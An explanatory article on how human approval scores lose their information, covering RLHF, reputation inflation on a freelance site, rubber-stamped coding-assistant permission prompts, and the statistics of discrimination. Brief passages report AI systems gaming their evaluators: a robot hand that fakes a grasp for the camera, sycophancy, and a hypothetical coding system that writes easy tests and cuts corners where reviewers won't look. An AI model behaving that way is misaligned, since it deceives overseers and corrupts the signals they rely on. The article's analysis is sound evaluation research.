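# When raters approve everything: how human approval scores lose their information, and how to detect and repair it

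## What an approval score is supposed to do

Developers of AI systems often measure quality by asking people to judge the output. A user presses thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's answer, a paid contractor gives a summary four stars out of five, or a programmer accepts or refuses a command that a coding assistant proposes. An *approval score* combines many such judgements of a *candidate*, either as the share that are positive or as an average rating. The candidate may be a single response, a version of a model, or a human worker whose output other people review.

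Developers mainly use approval scores to train models, choose between versions, and help decide whether to release one to the public. In each case, the score stands in for quality, which nobody has measured directly. That makes approval a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the thing they want. The proxy works as long as better candidates get more approval than worse ones. If raters approve nearly everything, whether to be agreeable or out of habit, it fails because good and bad candidates get almost the same high score.

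### Why developers ask people at all

A program can check the answer to a sum or run tests on a piece of code, so tasks like these need no human opinion. But no program can settle which of two poems is better. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. He adds that judging is far easier than producing, so people can reliably pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves.

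Goals that sound concrete can be just as hard to pin down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and if the function is simple and only roughly captures egg-scrambling, the robot will often score highly without scrambling the eggs as intended. Showing the robot what to do doesn't always help, because some robots have many joints and bodies quite unlike ours. But a person watching can still see whether the robot scrambled the eggs.

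People had trained machines on human ratings before 2017, but Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach work with large neural networks and with behaviour far more complicated than earlier systems had learned. In their best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgements, which took a person less than an hour, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant. This comparison proves little because it rests on the researchers' own taste on a single task, but it shows what they hoped to gain from human ratings.

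### From judgement to trained model

In the 2017 method, a program under training (the agent) acts in a simulated world. The system cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows a person two clips at a time. The person picks the better one, calls a tie, or says that the two can't be compared. A second neural network, now usually called the *reward model*, learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in the agent's training. The agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise this reward, and raters then compare clips of the new behaviour.

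The reward model is needed because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of their agents' interactions. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

The mathematics is short. The reward model gives each clip a number, r, and the method assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

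exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the two clips have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by one point, the probability is about 73%, and if it is ahead by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it works much like Elo ratings in chess. Only the difference between the rewards affects the prediction, which matters a great deal for approval scores. Adding ten points to every clip's reward would leave every prediction the same. Because the comparisons don't determine the average reward, the researchers reset it to zero.

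Developers train language models in a similar way. They start with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then train it on examples of good responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, developers score them with a set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety. Others measure whether users like the answer, and one of these can come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

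The reward model predicts approval, which is itself a stand-in for quality, and either substitution can fail on its own. The prediction failed when Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of a run. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, so rallies went on almost indefinitely. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training guards against this, because raters see the odd behaviour and can mark it down.

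Collecting new comparisons doesn't help when the raters themselves are wrong. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it fooled the evaluators by moving its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about learning systems, retells the case and points out that the raters saw the scene from a single perspective. More judgements from the same camera would only have reinforced the trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

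The hand anecdote comes from the blog post and does not appear in the paper. OpenAI did not say how many evaluators the hand fooled or how often, but the mechanism is easy to follow. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* includes an appendix with the instructions given to paid raters in the main experiments. Raters were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they witnessed. This is sensible advice, but it means the score can only reflect what a rater can see.

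### Choosing versions and gating releases

A company can also use approval to decide which of two versions of a model to keep, without training either. It can run an A/B test, which gives each version to a different group of users and compares their reactions, or it can show people answers from both and ask which they prefer. Arena, a public leaderboard, uses the second approach. Its visitors see responses from two anonymous models side by side and vote for one, and by June 2026 it had counted more than 82 million votes. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) explains that the company sells model developers detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users.

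A release gate is a check on whether a version is good enough to release at all. In 2025, OpenAI described running standard tests, hands-on trials by internal experts and safety evaluations, followed by a small A/B test in which it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025, these user signals tipped the decision to launch a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

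Some approval gates control only a single action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. The share of these requests that the user approves is also an approval score.

### Level and discrimination

An approval score has a level, which is how high it is, and *discrimination*, which is how well it separates better candidates from worse ones. People tend to report the level ("users approved 96% of answers") and assume that the score discriminates.

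Training and selection depend almost entirely on discrimination. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the result of the formula above, and a company choosing between two versions only needs to know which is better. A release gate also depends on discrimination, even though it compares the level with a threshold, because clearing the threshold is only reassuring if a bad version would have missed it.

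*CogEvol* (2026), a paper on generating educational web pages, gives a clear example, though its judge was an AI model and not a person. Under its original instructions, the judge gave one model's pages an average of 4.88 for scientific correctness, and 91% of the pages got the top mark. A system trained on such scores can learn almost nothing from them. *CogEvol* notes that making the judge stricter on every page alike would lower the averages without bringing the scores any closer to human ratings of the same pages. The judge had to give different marks to pages of different quality.

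For yes-or-no approval, two rates measure how well a rater separates good items from bad. The *true approval rate* is the share of good items that the rater approves, and the *false approval rate* is the share of bad items that the rater approves. *Youden's index*, or J, is the true rate minus the false rate. A perfect rater has a J of 1. A J of zero means that approval carries no information about quality. A rater who approves everything has a J of zero, and so does one who flips a coin for each item, even though the first approves 100% of items and the second about 50%.

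Neither rate can be calculated from ordinary ratings, because nobody knows which items were good. The direct way to measure them is to mix items of known quality, called *planted items*, into a rater's work without telling the rater.

### Three ways to get a high average

A high average may mean that the candidates are good, that the raters approve good and bad candidates alike, or that the candidates have learned to win approval without deserving it. More than one of these can be true at once, and it is impossible to tell from the average alone which apply.

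Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requested commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic points out, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But Anthropic also thinks that a rate this high suggests many users are approving by reflex. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes this as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

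As evidence that users approve commands by reflex, Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is suggestive, since it shows that they can say no, but it isn't conclusive. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command, so even a careful user might reject far more plans than commands. Anthropic was also announcing an automated replacement for these prompts, which gave it a reason to emphasize the weakness of human review. Safe commands and inattentive users would explain the 97% approval rate about equally well, and both likely contribute to it.

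Raters can be undiscerning in two ways. *Leniency* is a tendency to score work above what it deserves. A lenient rater may have read every word and noticed every fault, but still give a high mark out of kindness or to avoid an argument. A lenient teacher who adds ten points to every essay still ranks the essays correctly, at least until the marks pile up at the top of the scale. *Rubber-stamping* is approving work with little or no regard to what it contains, so the scores don't rank the work at all.

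When candidates have learned to win approval, the raters may still be fully attentive, as they presumably were with the robot hand. In language models the most familiar form is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what pleases them rather than what is true or useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a possible flaw in the training signal. Raters may give more positive feedback to responses that match their own views, which rewards the model for agreeing with them. The paper also describes a hypothetical but realistic coding system that is rewarded for the number of its code changes that human reviewers approve. Such a system could learn to write mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look.

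Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the same course, describes how Meta advertised second place on Arena's leaderboard for Llama 4 in April 2025. The model that earned that place was an experimental variant tuned for Arena's voters, with long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released landed far down the table once Arena ranked it. Even careful voters may have really enjoyed the enthusiastic answers, and Lambert argues elsewhere in the lecture that style is a real part of what people value. But a developer who wanted to know which model was more useful learned instead which answers voters preferred.

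This case also shows that widely spread scores don't necessarily measure quality. Arena's votes clearly separated the two versions of Llama 4, but the difference may have been only in how charming voters found them.

### Two candidates and two raters

A small invented example illustrates these quantities. Candidates A and B are two versions of a chatbot, and each of their answers is either good or bad. A gives good answers 70% of the time and B 90% of the time, so B is much better.

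Two people rate the answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. One is attentive and the other is agreeable.

| Rater | True approval rate (good answers approved) | False approval rate (bad answers approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 95% | 20% |
| Agreeable | 99% | 95% |

The attentive rater makes some mistakes, approving one bad answer in five and giving a few good answers a thumbs down. The agreeable rater notices some difference in quality and approves bad answers slightly less often than good ones, but gives hardly any answer a thumbs down.

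Each rater treats the two chatbots alike and is as likely to approve a bad answer from A as one from B. This assumes that neither chatbot has learned to please raters. Real chatbots may well have, but leaving that out isolates the effect of undiscerning raters on the score.

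## Why raters approve work that does not deserve it

The agreeable rater in the example approves 95% of bad answers. She may be lenient because rejecting them would have bad consequences for her, or she may be approving answers without reading them. The scores are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Promising to keep her ratings secret might make her honest if she is being lenient, but it wouldn't help if she hasn't read the answers.

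The clearest evidence of leniency comes from online marketplaces, where people rate each other in public after a sale or a job.

### A labour market where nearly everyone gets five stars

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work. When a job ends, the employer gives the freelancer one to five stars on each of six qualities, including skill and communication, and the site combines these into a single rating. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and about half of that rise came in 2007. The share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85%, which the researchers say took six years, although the ratings they plot cover more than nine. The share that got three stars or fewer fell from nearly 30% to almost none.

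The researchers also obtained ratings from a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a rental site and a site for services. The average rating rose on all four.

None of this proves that standards fell, because the site may have become better at matching employers with freelancers, and weak freelancers may have left. But in 2013 the site started privately asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. It promised that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see the answer. About 15% of employers said "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public over the same period.

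Among the employers who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Satisfied employers almost never gave low public ratings, since 95.7% of those who would definitely rehire rated the freelancer at the very top of the scale. So the dissatisfied employers who gave high ratings had noticed the bad work and were willing to report it privately, but they did not reflect it in their public scores.

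Employers may inflate ratings partly because they fear revenge. The site reveals both sides' ratings at the same moment, so a freelancer can't answer a bad rating with another, but he can still complain or refuse to help later. In a survey by the site, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Others said they didn't want to harm the freelancer. Strangers often rely mainly on a public rating when deciding whether to hire someone, and an employer who knows this may feel that two stars is too harsh for a mediocre logo.

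### How much of the rise came from lower standards

Employers on the site usually write a comment alongside their star rating. Filippas and colleagues used these comments to estimate how much of the rise in ratings came from greater satisfaction rather than leniency. They trained a program on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter in their data to predict star ratings from the words, then used it to estimate what each later comment would have earned by that quarter's standards. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 stars at the beginning of 2006 to 4.86 ten years later, but the ratings predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. Employers were probably somewhat more satisfied, since their comments became warmer, but the change in wording doesn't account for the other 0.61 stars, about two thirds of the rise.

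The share of the rise attributed to lower standards depends a good deal on the method. When the researchers trained the program on a larger set of comments from later years, the share fell to 57%. They also ran a check that needs no prediction, comparing the stars given with 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015. The 2015 ratings were 0.11 stars higher on average, about half of the overall rise between those years. In a later draft of *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) report that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), had attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards.

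The researchers regard their estimates as lower bounds because written praise can inflate too, in which case the comparison misses part of the inflation. One employer described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the method could also err in the other direction. Short comments often give a program too little information to predict a rating precisely, so its predictions stay close to the average it learned. If employers really became much happier, the predictions would rise by less than their happiness did, and the shortfall would look like inflation. The private answers are better evidence that standards fell, because between June 2014 and February 2015 private scores dropped while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. How much standards fell over the whole decade is less certain.

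Lower standards seem to have made the ranking of freelancers on this site less reliable, though they don't always have that effect. In their 2020 draft, Filippas and colleagues found that noise, the variation in ratings not explained by differences between freelancers, rose from 32% of the total variation in 2007 to 70% in 2016. This calculation assumes that freelancers' abilities stayed as spread out as before. If freelancers had become more alike, the noise share would have risen even if employers rated honestly.

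### What happened when the site published the private scores

In March 2015 the site announced that it would show a new average, computed from the private scores, on each freelancer's profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that a freelancer normally couldn't work out which employer had given which score. By then employers were answering the private question on a scale from 0 to 10.

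The private scores started to rise immediately, but the scores that the researchers' program predicted from employers' comments did not, which suggests that employers had not become happier. The gap between the two grew by a small amount, about 0.13 points on average, or 8% of the gap's standard deviation. But it kept widening by about 0.011 points a month. Filippas and colleagues calculated that at this pace the average score would reach the top of the scale in about seven years, though they were extrapolating from little more than a year of data.

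Employers remained anonymous throughout, so fear of retaliation by freelancers can't easily explain the change. But a low score could now make a freelancer lose work, which points to guilt as the main reason for leniency. The researchers found support for this in an experiment on Airbnb, the home-sharing site, where revealing both sides' ratings simultaneously lowered the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points. If fear of retaliation were the main cause, the share should have fallen much more.

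The 2020 draft also offers another explanation, that freelancers may have started telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. Employers would then be responding to pressure or to new knowledge of the harm, and the experiment can't separate these from guilt they felt unprompted. In either case, anonymity was not enough to keep employers candid once their scores had consequences. The private scores averaged more than nine out of ten even before the site published them, so "candid" here doesn't mean harsh.

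### A model of the reluctant rater

Filippas and colleagues built a mathematical model of this behaviour. Freelancers are either strong or weak, and strong ones succeed at more of their jobs. After each job, the employer gives a good or a bad rating. The next employer sees only that rating and pays whatever it implies the freelancer is worth. A bad rating therefore lowers the freelancer's next wage by an amount called the wage penalty, Δw.

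An employer gets some satisfaction, b, from telling the truth. But she also feels a fraction, c, of the freelancer's loss, through guilt or through the complaints she has to deal with. After a successful job she has no reason to lie. After a bad job she gives a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c × Δw

Employers differ in c, so some lie and others don't. If p is the share who are honest about bad work, the wage penalty is

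Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q₁ − q₂)² / (k − pk²)

where θ is the share of freelancers who are strong, q₁ and q₂ are the success rates of strong and weak freelancers, and k is the share of all jobs that go badly. The model has a convenient link to Youden's index. Good work always gets a good rating, so the true approval rate is 100%, and the false approval rate is 1 − p. J is therefore equal to p, the share of employers who are honest about bad work.

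In one of the researchers' illustrations, half of freelancers are strong and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and succeed 20% of the time. If every employer is honest, a freelancer with a good rating earns 0.68 (counting a successful job as worth 1) and one with a bad rating earns 0.32, so the penalty for a bad rating is 0.36. Now suppose, for simplicity, that honesty is worth 0.09 to every employer and that c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the three quarters of employers whose c is above 0.25 would rather lie than impose that penalty.

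Employers don't all switch at once, because each one faces the choice only when a job goes badly. As lying spreads, good ratings become less impressive, since some now go to bad work. Freelancers with good ratings then earn less, so the penalty shrinks and fewer employers have a reason to lie. The market settles when 40% of employers are honest about bad work and the penalty is down to 0.225. By then 80% of ratings are good, up from 50%, although the work hasn't changed, and Youden's index has fallen from 1 to 0.4.

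This reproduces the shape of the real data, where ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of reviewers on another rating platform, also suggests that people become more lenient over time. It found that newcomers who hadn't yet absorbed the community's habits were less likely to inflate their ratings.

However, the model doesn't support the spiral proposed in the paper's introduction, in which bad ratings become rarer, each one does more harm, and raters become even more reluctant to give them. In the formula, the penalty instead gets smaller as p falls. A bad rating in this model is always honest, so it means the same thing however rare it is, and only good ratings lose their value.

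An appendix to the 2020 draft comes closer to the spiral by adding a third result, a disaster. Only weak freelancers cause disasters, and every employer reports them. As more employers cover up ordinary failures, disasters account for a growing share of bad ratings. Suppose weak freelancers cause a disaster on one job in ten. If all employers are honest, a freelancer with a bad rating has a 20% chance of being strong. If only one employer in ten still reports ordinary failures, the chance falls to about 10%, and if none do, it falls to zero. A bad rating therefore becomes stronger evidence that a freelancer is weak as bad ratings become rarer. But the gap in pay between a good and a bad rating doesn't have to widen, because good ratings may be losing value too.

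The spiral is easier to believe on a five-star scale, which a model with only two ratings can't represent. Four stars put a freelancer above the site's average in early 2007 and far below it in 2016, so an employer who thought the work was fine but unremarkable had to give more and more stars to avoid doing damage. Similarly, anything less than five stars counts as bad on Uber and Lyft. The spiral is a plausible explanation for why ratings kept rising, but it remains a hypothesis. There is much better evidence that employers hold back when a rating has consequences.

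In the 2019 abstract of *Reputation Inflation*, the researchers wrote that raters feel pressure to rate highly because they don't want to harm the seller, and that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". In the journal version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) are more cautious about causes. They attribute "much of" the rise in ratings to inflation, and in the abstract they say only that they consider "the likely causes". The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), is less careful. It quotes a statement that greater satisfaction is not why five-star feedback is increasing, even though the researchers' own estimates attribute part of the increase to satisfaction.

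Leniency should also be weaker where raters don't think a low rating would hurt anyone, and ratings of films and products do tend to be lower and more spread out. But a small change can bring leniency back. In a study of hotel reviews that Filippas and colleagues cite, fewer guests left bad reviews on a travel website after hotels began replying to them, although the hotels were no better. The replies may have embarrassed guests or reminded them that a person was reading.

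### When raters stop looking

An employer on the labour market has usually worked with the freelancer for days or weeks and can hardly avoid forming an opinion. But someone who rates hundreds of chatbot answers or approves hundreds of commands has to make an effort to judge each one.

Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. According to Jon Krosnick's *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991), a respondent who answers carefully has to understand the question, search her memory, form a judgement from what she finds and fit it to one of the answers offered. Many people do only enough of this to produce an acceptable answer, which Krosnick calls *satisficing*. They may hurry through each step, or skip the searching and judging and choose something that looks reasonable. Krosnick expects more satisficing when the question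 is harder, the respondent is less able to answer it, or she doesn't much care.

One result is *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In Krosnick's account, people considering a statement tend to think first of reasons it might be true, and those who stop early never reach the reasons against it. An approval button encourages the same shortcut, because pressing it means agreeing that the work is fine. But people also agree out of politeness, so we can't tell from acquiescence alone whether a rater was being lazy or polite.

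Inattention gets worse when bad items are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening. People searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything stop searching sooner. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

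Raters have some reason to approve work without reading it. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that reading a command properly takes ten seconds. A programmer would have to read for almost three hours, on average, to find one dangerous command, and if she approved everything unread she would be right 99.9% of the time. As a system improves and makes fewer mistakes, its users will probably miss a larger share of the ones it still makes, so human approval becomes a less reliable safeguard.

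### Programmers and the dangerous command

Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but that rate alone can't show whether the commands were safe or the users were inattentive. Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, since only the text of the prompt had changed.

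Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so the false approval rate was 86.4%. Even if the testers approved every safe command they saw, their Youden's index was at most 0.136, close to the 0 of a score that carries no information.

Testers also caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, and from Wolfe's results we would expect a similar decline as people learn that prompts are nearly always harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because more than four in five did so even when the command came early.

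Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated classifier that now approves or blocks commands in place of the user, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding a tester after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The 89% is an incomplete measure of the classifier's quality because it leaves out safe commands blocked by mistake, and a program that blocked every command would score 100%.

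There are good reasons to treat these figures with caution. Anthropic was testing its own product. More importantly, the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. A tester could have read the command carefully, understood it and approved it because losing a folder there didn't matter. Programmers with their own code at stake would presumably catch more. But the testers knew someone was evaluating their work, which may have made them more careful than usual.

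Anthropic's data from real projects suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the sessions, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

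The experiment doesn't show why testers approved, but kindness is an unlikely reason, since nobody loses a job when a programmer refuses a command. Users aren't shy about saying no to Claude either, because they often reject its plans. Many would prefer that Claude didn't ask at all, and 62% of users have either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. A refusal does inconvenience the user herself, because it interrupts her own work.

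### People who look and still agree

Attentive raters can also approve too much if they see a suggested answer before forming their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations on subjects such as vaccine decisions and housing. An excerpt might deserve several labels or none, and reasonable people often disagreed about which ones applied.

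One group of workers labelled excerpts without help. Others saw labels that an AI model had suggested, either in a line of text below the excerpt, in the same line with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted among the answers. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Workers who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly, and they felt more confident in their answers.

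In the main set of excerpts, workers with suggestions took between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt on average, compared with 54 for workers without help. If they had stopped reading, they should have been faster. They may have spent the extra time on an additional question about whether the suggestions were helpful. The researchers had also mixed in test questions with fairly clear answers, and workers with suggestions didn't fail these significantly more often than workers without.

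This looks more like *anchoring*, in which the first plausible answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it. The test questions were easy, so they rule out only severe inattention. And where several labels are defensible, accepting a suggestion isn't necessarily a mistake. But when Schroeder and colleagues evaluated AI models using the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly, and models had helped produce those labels. Approval scores could be inflated in a similar way whenever raters see a finished answer and only have to say whether it is acceptable.

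### Do people paid to judge AI share the freelancer problem?

An annotator who gives a chatbot's answer one star doesn't put anyone out of work, and the chatbot won't complain to her. In the model's terms, the penalty she might feel guilty about is zero, so she should be honest if she values honesty at all. The kind of leniency that Filippas and colleagues found should mostly disappear.

The pressure to approve could return wherever a low score would affect the people whose work is being rated. A contractor who reviews another contractor's labels is in much the same position as an employer rating a worker on a labour market. So is an employee who tests a new model before release and knows that a low score will delay a launch her colleagues have worked on for months.

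Annotators may have selfish reasons to approve, too. If a low mark requires a written explanation and a high one doesn't, an annotator paid a fixed amount per item earns less per hour by giving honest low marks. If a company checks each annotator's ratings against everyone else's, the safest rating is the usual one, and once most annotators approve nearly everything, a careful annotator looks unreliable. These are guesses from the incentives, and the marketplace studies can't confirm them because they examined a different deterrent, the harm a low rating does to the person being rated. Guilt and wages can't fully explain generous ratings, since AI judges can give them too.

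So the marketplace evidence is a poor guide to how much annotators inflate their ratings. Their work is closer to answering permission prompts or reviewing suggested labels, where the bigger danger is that people don't check carefully enough or anchor on the answer they are shown.

### Using privacy to tell the two apart

A lenient rater isn't reporting her real opinion, so she should approve less bad work when she no longer expects her rating to have consequences. This happened on the labour market when the site asked its private question. Privacy should make no difference to a rater who hasn't looked at the work, because she has no opinion to hide. The paid testers fit this pattern, since most of them approved the dangerous command even though a refusal couldn't have hurt anyone. But Anthropic never compared private approvals with public ones, so its experiment is only indirect evidence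 that privacy makes no difference to raters who haven't looked.

Hiding the rater's name does not make a rating private enough to prevent inflation. The labour market kept employers anonymous when it published the averages of their scores, but the scores still inflated. To test for leniency, a company would have to promise raters that their ratings won't affect the candidate, and the raters would have to believe it.

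A comparison of public and private ratings should also use the same question for both. In the labour market, employers gave stars publicly and answered a question about rehiring privately, and an employer might be happy with the work but unwilling to pay the same price again. A new question might also make an inattentive rater check the work more carefully, and the rater would then seem more critical for reasons unrelated to privacy. A cleaner test would ask two randomly chosen groups the same question about the same work and promise privacy to only one of them. If both groups approve nearly everything, either the work is good or the raters aren't checking it, and planted items are needed to find out which.

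The timing of a privacy promise also matters, because leniency can turn into rubber-stamping. A rater who knows she will approve the work whatever its quality has no reason to read it. If the company promises her privacy only when she is about to submit her rating, she may have no problems to report because she hasn't read the work. The promise therefore has to come before she starts reading.

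## How much information a mostly positive score contains

The agreeable rater approves good answers slightly more often than bad ones, so her scores should favour B, the better chatbot, by some margin. To find the margin, let q be the share of a chatbot's answers that are good, t the rater's true approval rate and f her false approval rate. She approves a fraction t of the good answers and a fraction f of the bad ones, so

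approval score = t × q + f × (1 − q) = f + J × q

where J is Youden's index, t − f. If the same raters judge both chatbots in the same way, f is the same for both and disappears when we subtract one score from the other:

gap in approval = J × gap in quality

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for comparisons of language models by the share of responses that pass some check, whether the judge is a person or another model. If J is positive, the measured difference between two models is smaller than the true difference but still favors the better model, while if J is negative, the worse model scores higher.

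B gives good answers 20 percentage points more often than A. The two raters turn this into very different gaps:

| Rater | J | A's approval score | B's approval score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.75 | 72.5% | 87.5% | 15 points |
| Agreeable | 0.04 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 0.8 points |

Chatbot A gives three times as many bad answers as chatbot B, but someone who saw only the agreeable rater's scores would probably conclude that both are excellent and that it hardly matters which one to use.

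Accuracy is a misleading way to compare raters when most answers are good, because a rater can score well by usually saying yes. If 80% of answers are good, the attentive rater is right 92% of the time and the agreeable one 80%. Once more than about 95% are good, the agreeable rater is right more often, although her J is still only 0.04. Collot and colleagues describe a similar case with two judges looking for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge had an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.49, and the other had an accuracy of 85% and a J of 0.61. The first judge is more accurate but shrinks differences between models more.

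### How many judgements a comparison takes

A gap of 0.8 points is real, but chance can easily hide it. Suppose a company wants an 80% probability of detecting the gap (the *power* of the test), and accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. If a and b are the two approval scores, the standard approximation for the number of judgements it needs per chatbot is

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

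The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. A perfect rater would need 59 judgements per chatbot, the attentive rater about 108, and the agreeable rater about 4,300.

The agreeable rater's gap is almost 19 times smaller than the attentive rater's. Because the formula squares the gap, this alone would multiply the number of judgements by about 350, to roughly 38,000. But ratings also vary less when nearly all of them are positive. The term a(1 − a) is the variance of a single yes-or-no judgement, which is largest at 50% approval and falls to zero at 100%. Here the sum of the two variances is about nine times smaller, which brings the number of judgements down to 4,300.

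The same effect appears in *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018), a mathematical study of how quickly a platform can rank items from thumbs up and thumbs down. If the best of three items gets 50% positive ratings and the worst gets 10%, the ranking becomes reliable fastest when the middle item gets about 28%. This is below the 30% midpoint because ratings vary less near the bottom of the range, so a smaller gap is enough to tell items apart there.

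Garg and Johari also find that a platform trying mainly to identify its worst sellers does best if every seller in the top half gets positive ratings at least 80% of the time. So a high level of approval isn't a defect unless the bad items get it too.

Two equally high scores can also differ a good deal in how much information they contain. Suppose that nine in ten raters approve everything unread and the tenth is our attentive rater. A now scores 97.25% and B scores 98.75%, so both look about as good as they did to the agreeable rater. But the pooled J is 0.075, nearly twice the agreeable rater's, so the company needs about 1,360 judgements per chatbot instead of 4,300. The company would get the same scores, and lose the same amount of information, if every rater were attentive but, out of kindness, changed nine in ten of their thumbs down to thumbs up at random.

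All these numbers hold only if the judgements are independent. Fifty ratings from one user in the same mood provide less evidence than one rating from each of fifty users, so the number of judgements needed is usually higher.

### Measuring the loss in bits

The sample sizes above apply to one pair of chatbots. Information theory can instead measure how much a single judgement tells us about a single item. It starts from *entropy*, which is how uncertain we are about an outcome before we see it, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If a rater approves a share p of items, the entropy of her judgement is

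H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 97% approval, the rate Anthropic reported for permission prompts, each judgement has an entropy of 0.19 bits, so it can provide at most that much information about quality on average. Raters' approvals are expected, so a yes carries only 0.04 bits of surprise, while a no carries about five. Rejections account for most of the entropy even though they are rare.

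Buyers on eBay seem to give weight to a rare negative rating. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) cites research that found more than 90% of the eBay sellers it studied had at least 98% positive ratings. It also cites a study in which a seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it.

But entropy is only an upper limit on how much information a judgement contains about quality. A rater who flips a coin for each item produces a full bit of entropy per judgement and tells us nothing about quality. We therefore need the *mutual information* between judgement and quality, which is the part of the judgement's entropy that quality accounts for. It equals the judgement's entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about the judgement once we know whether the item is good.

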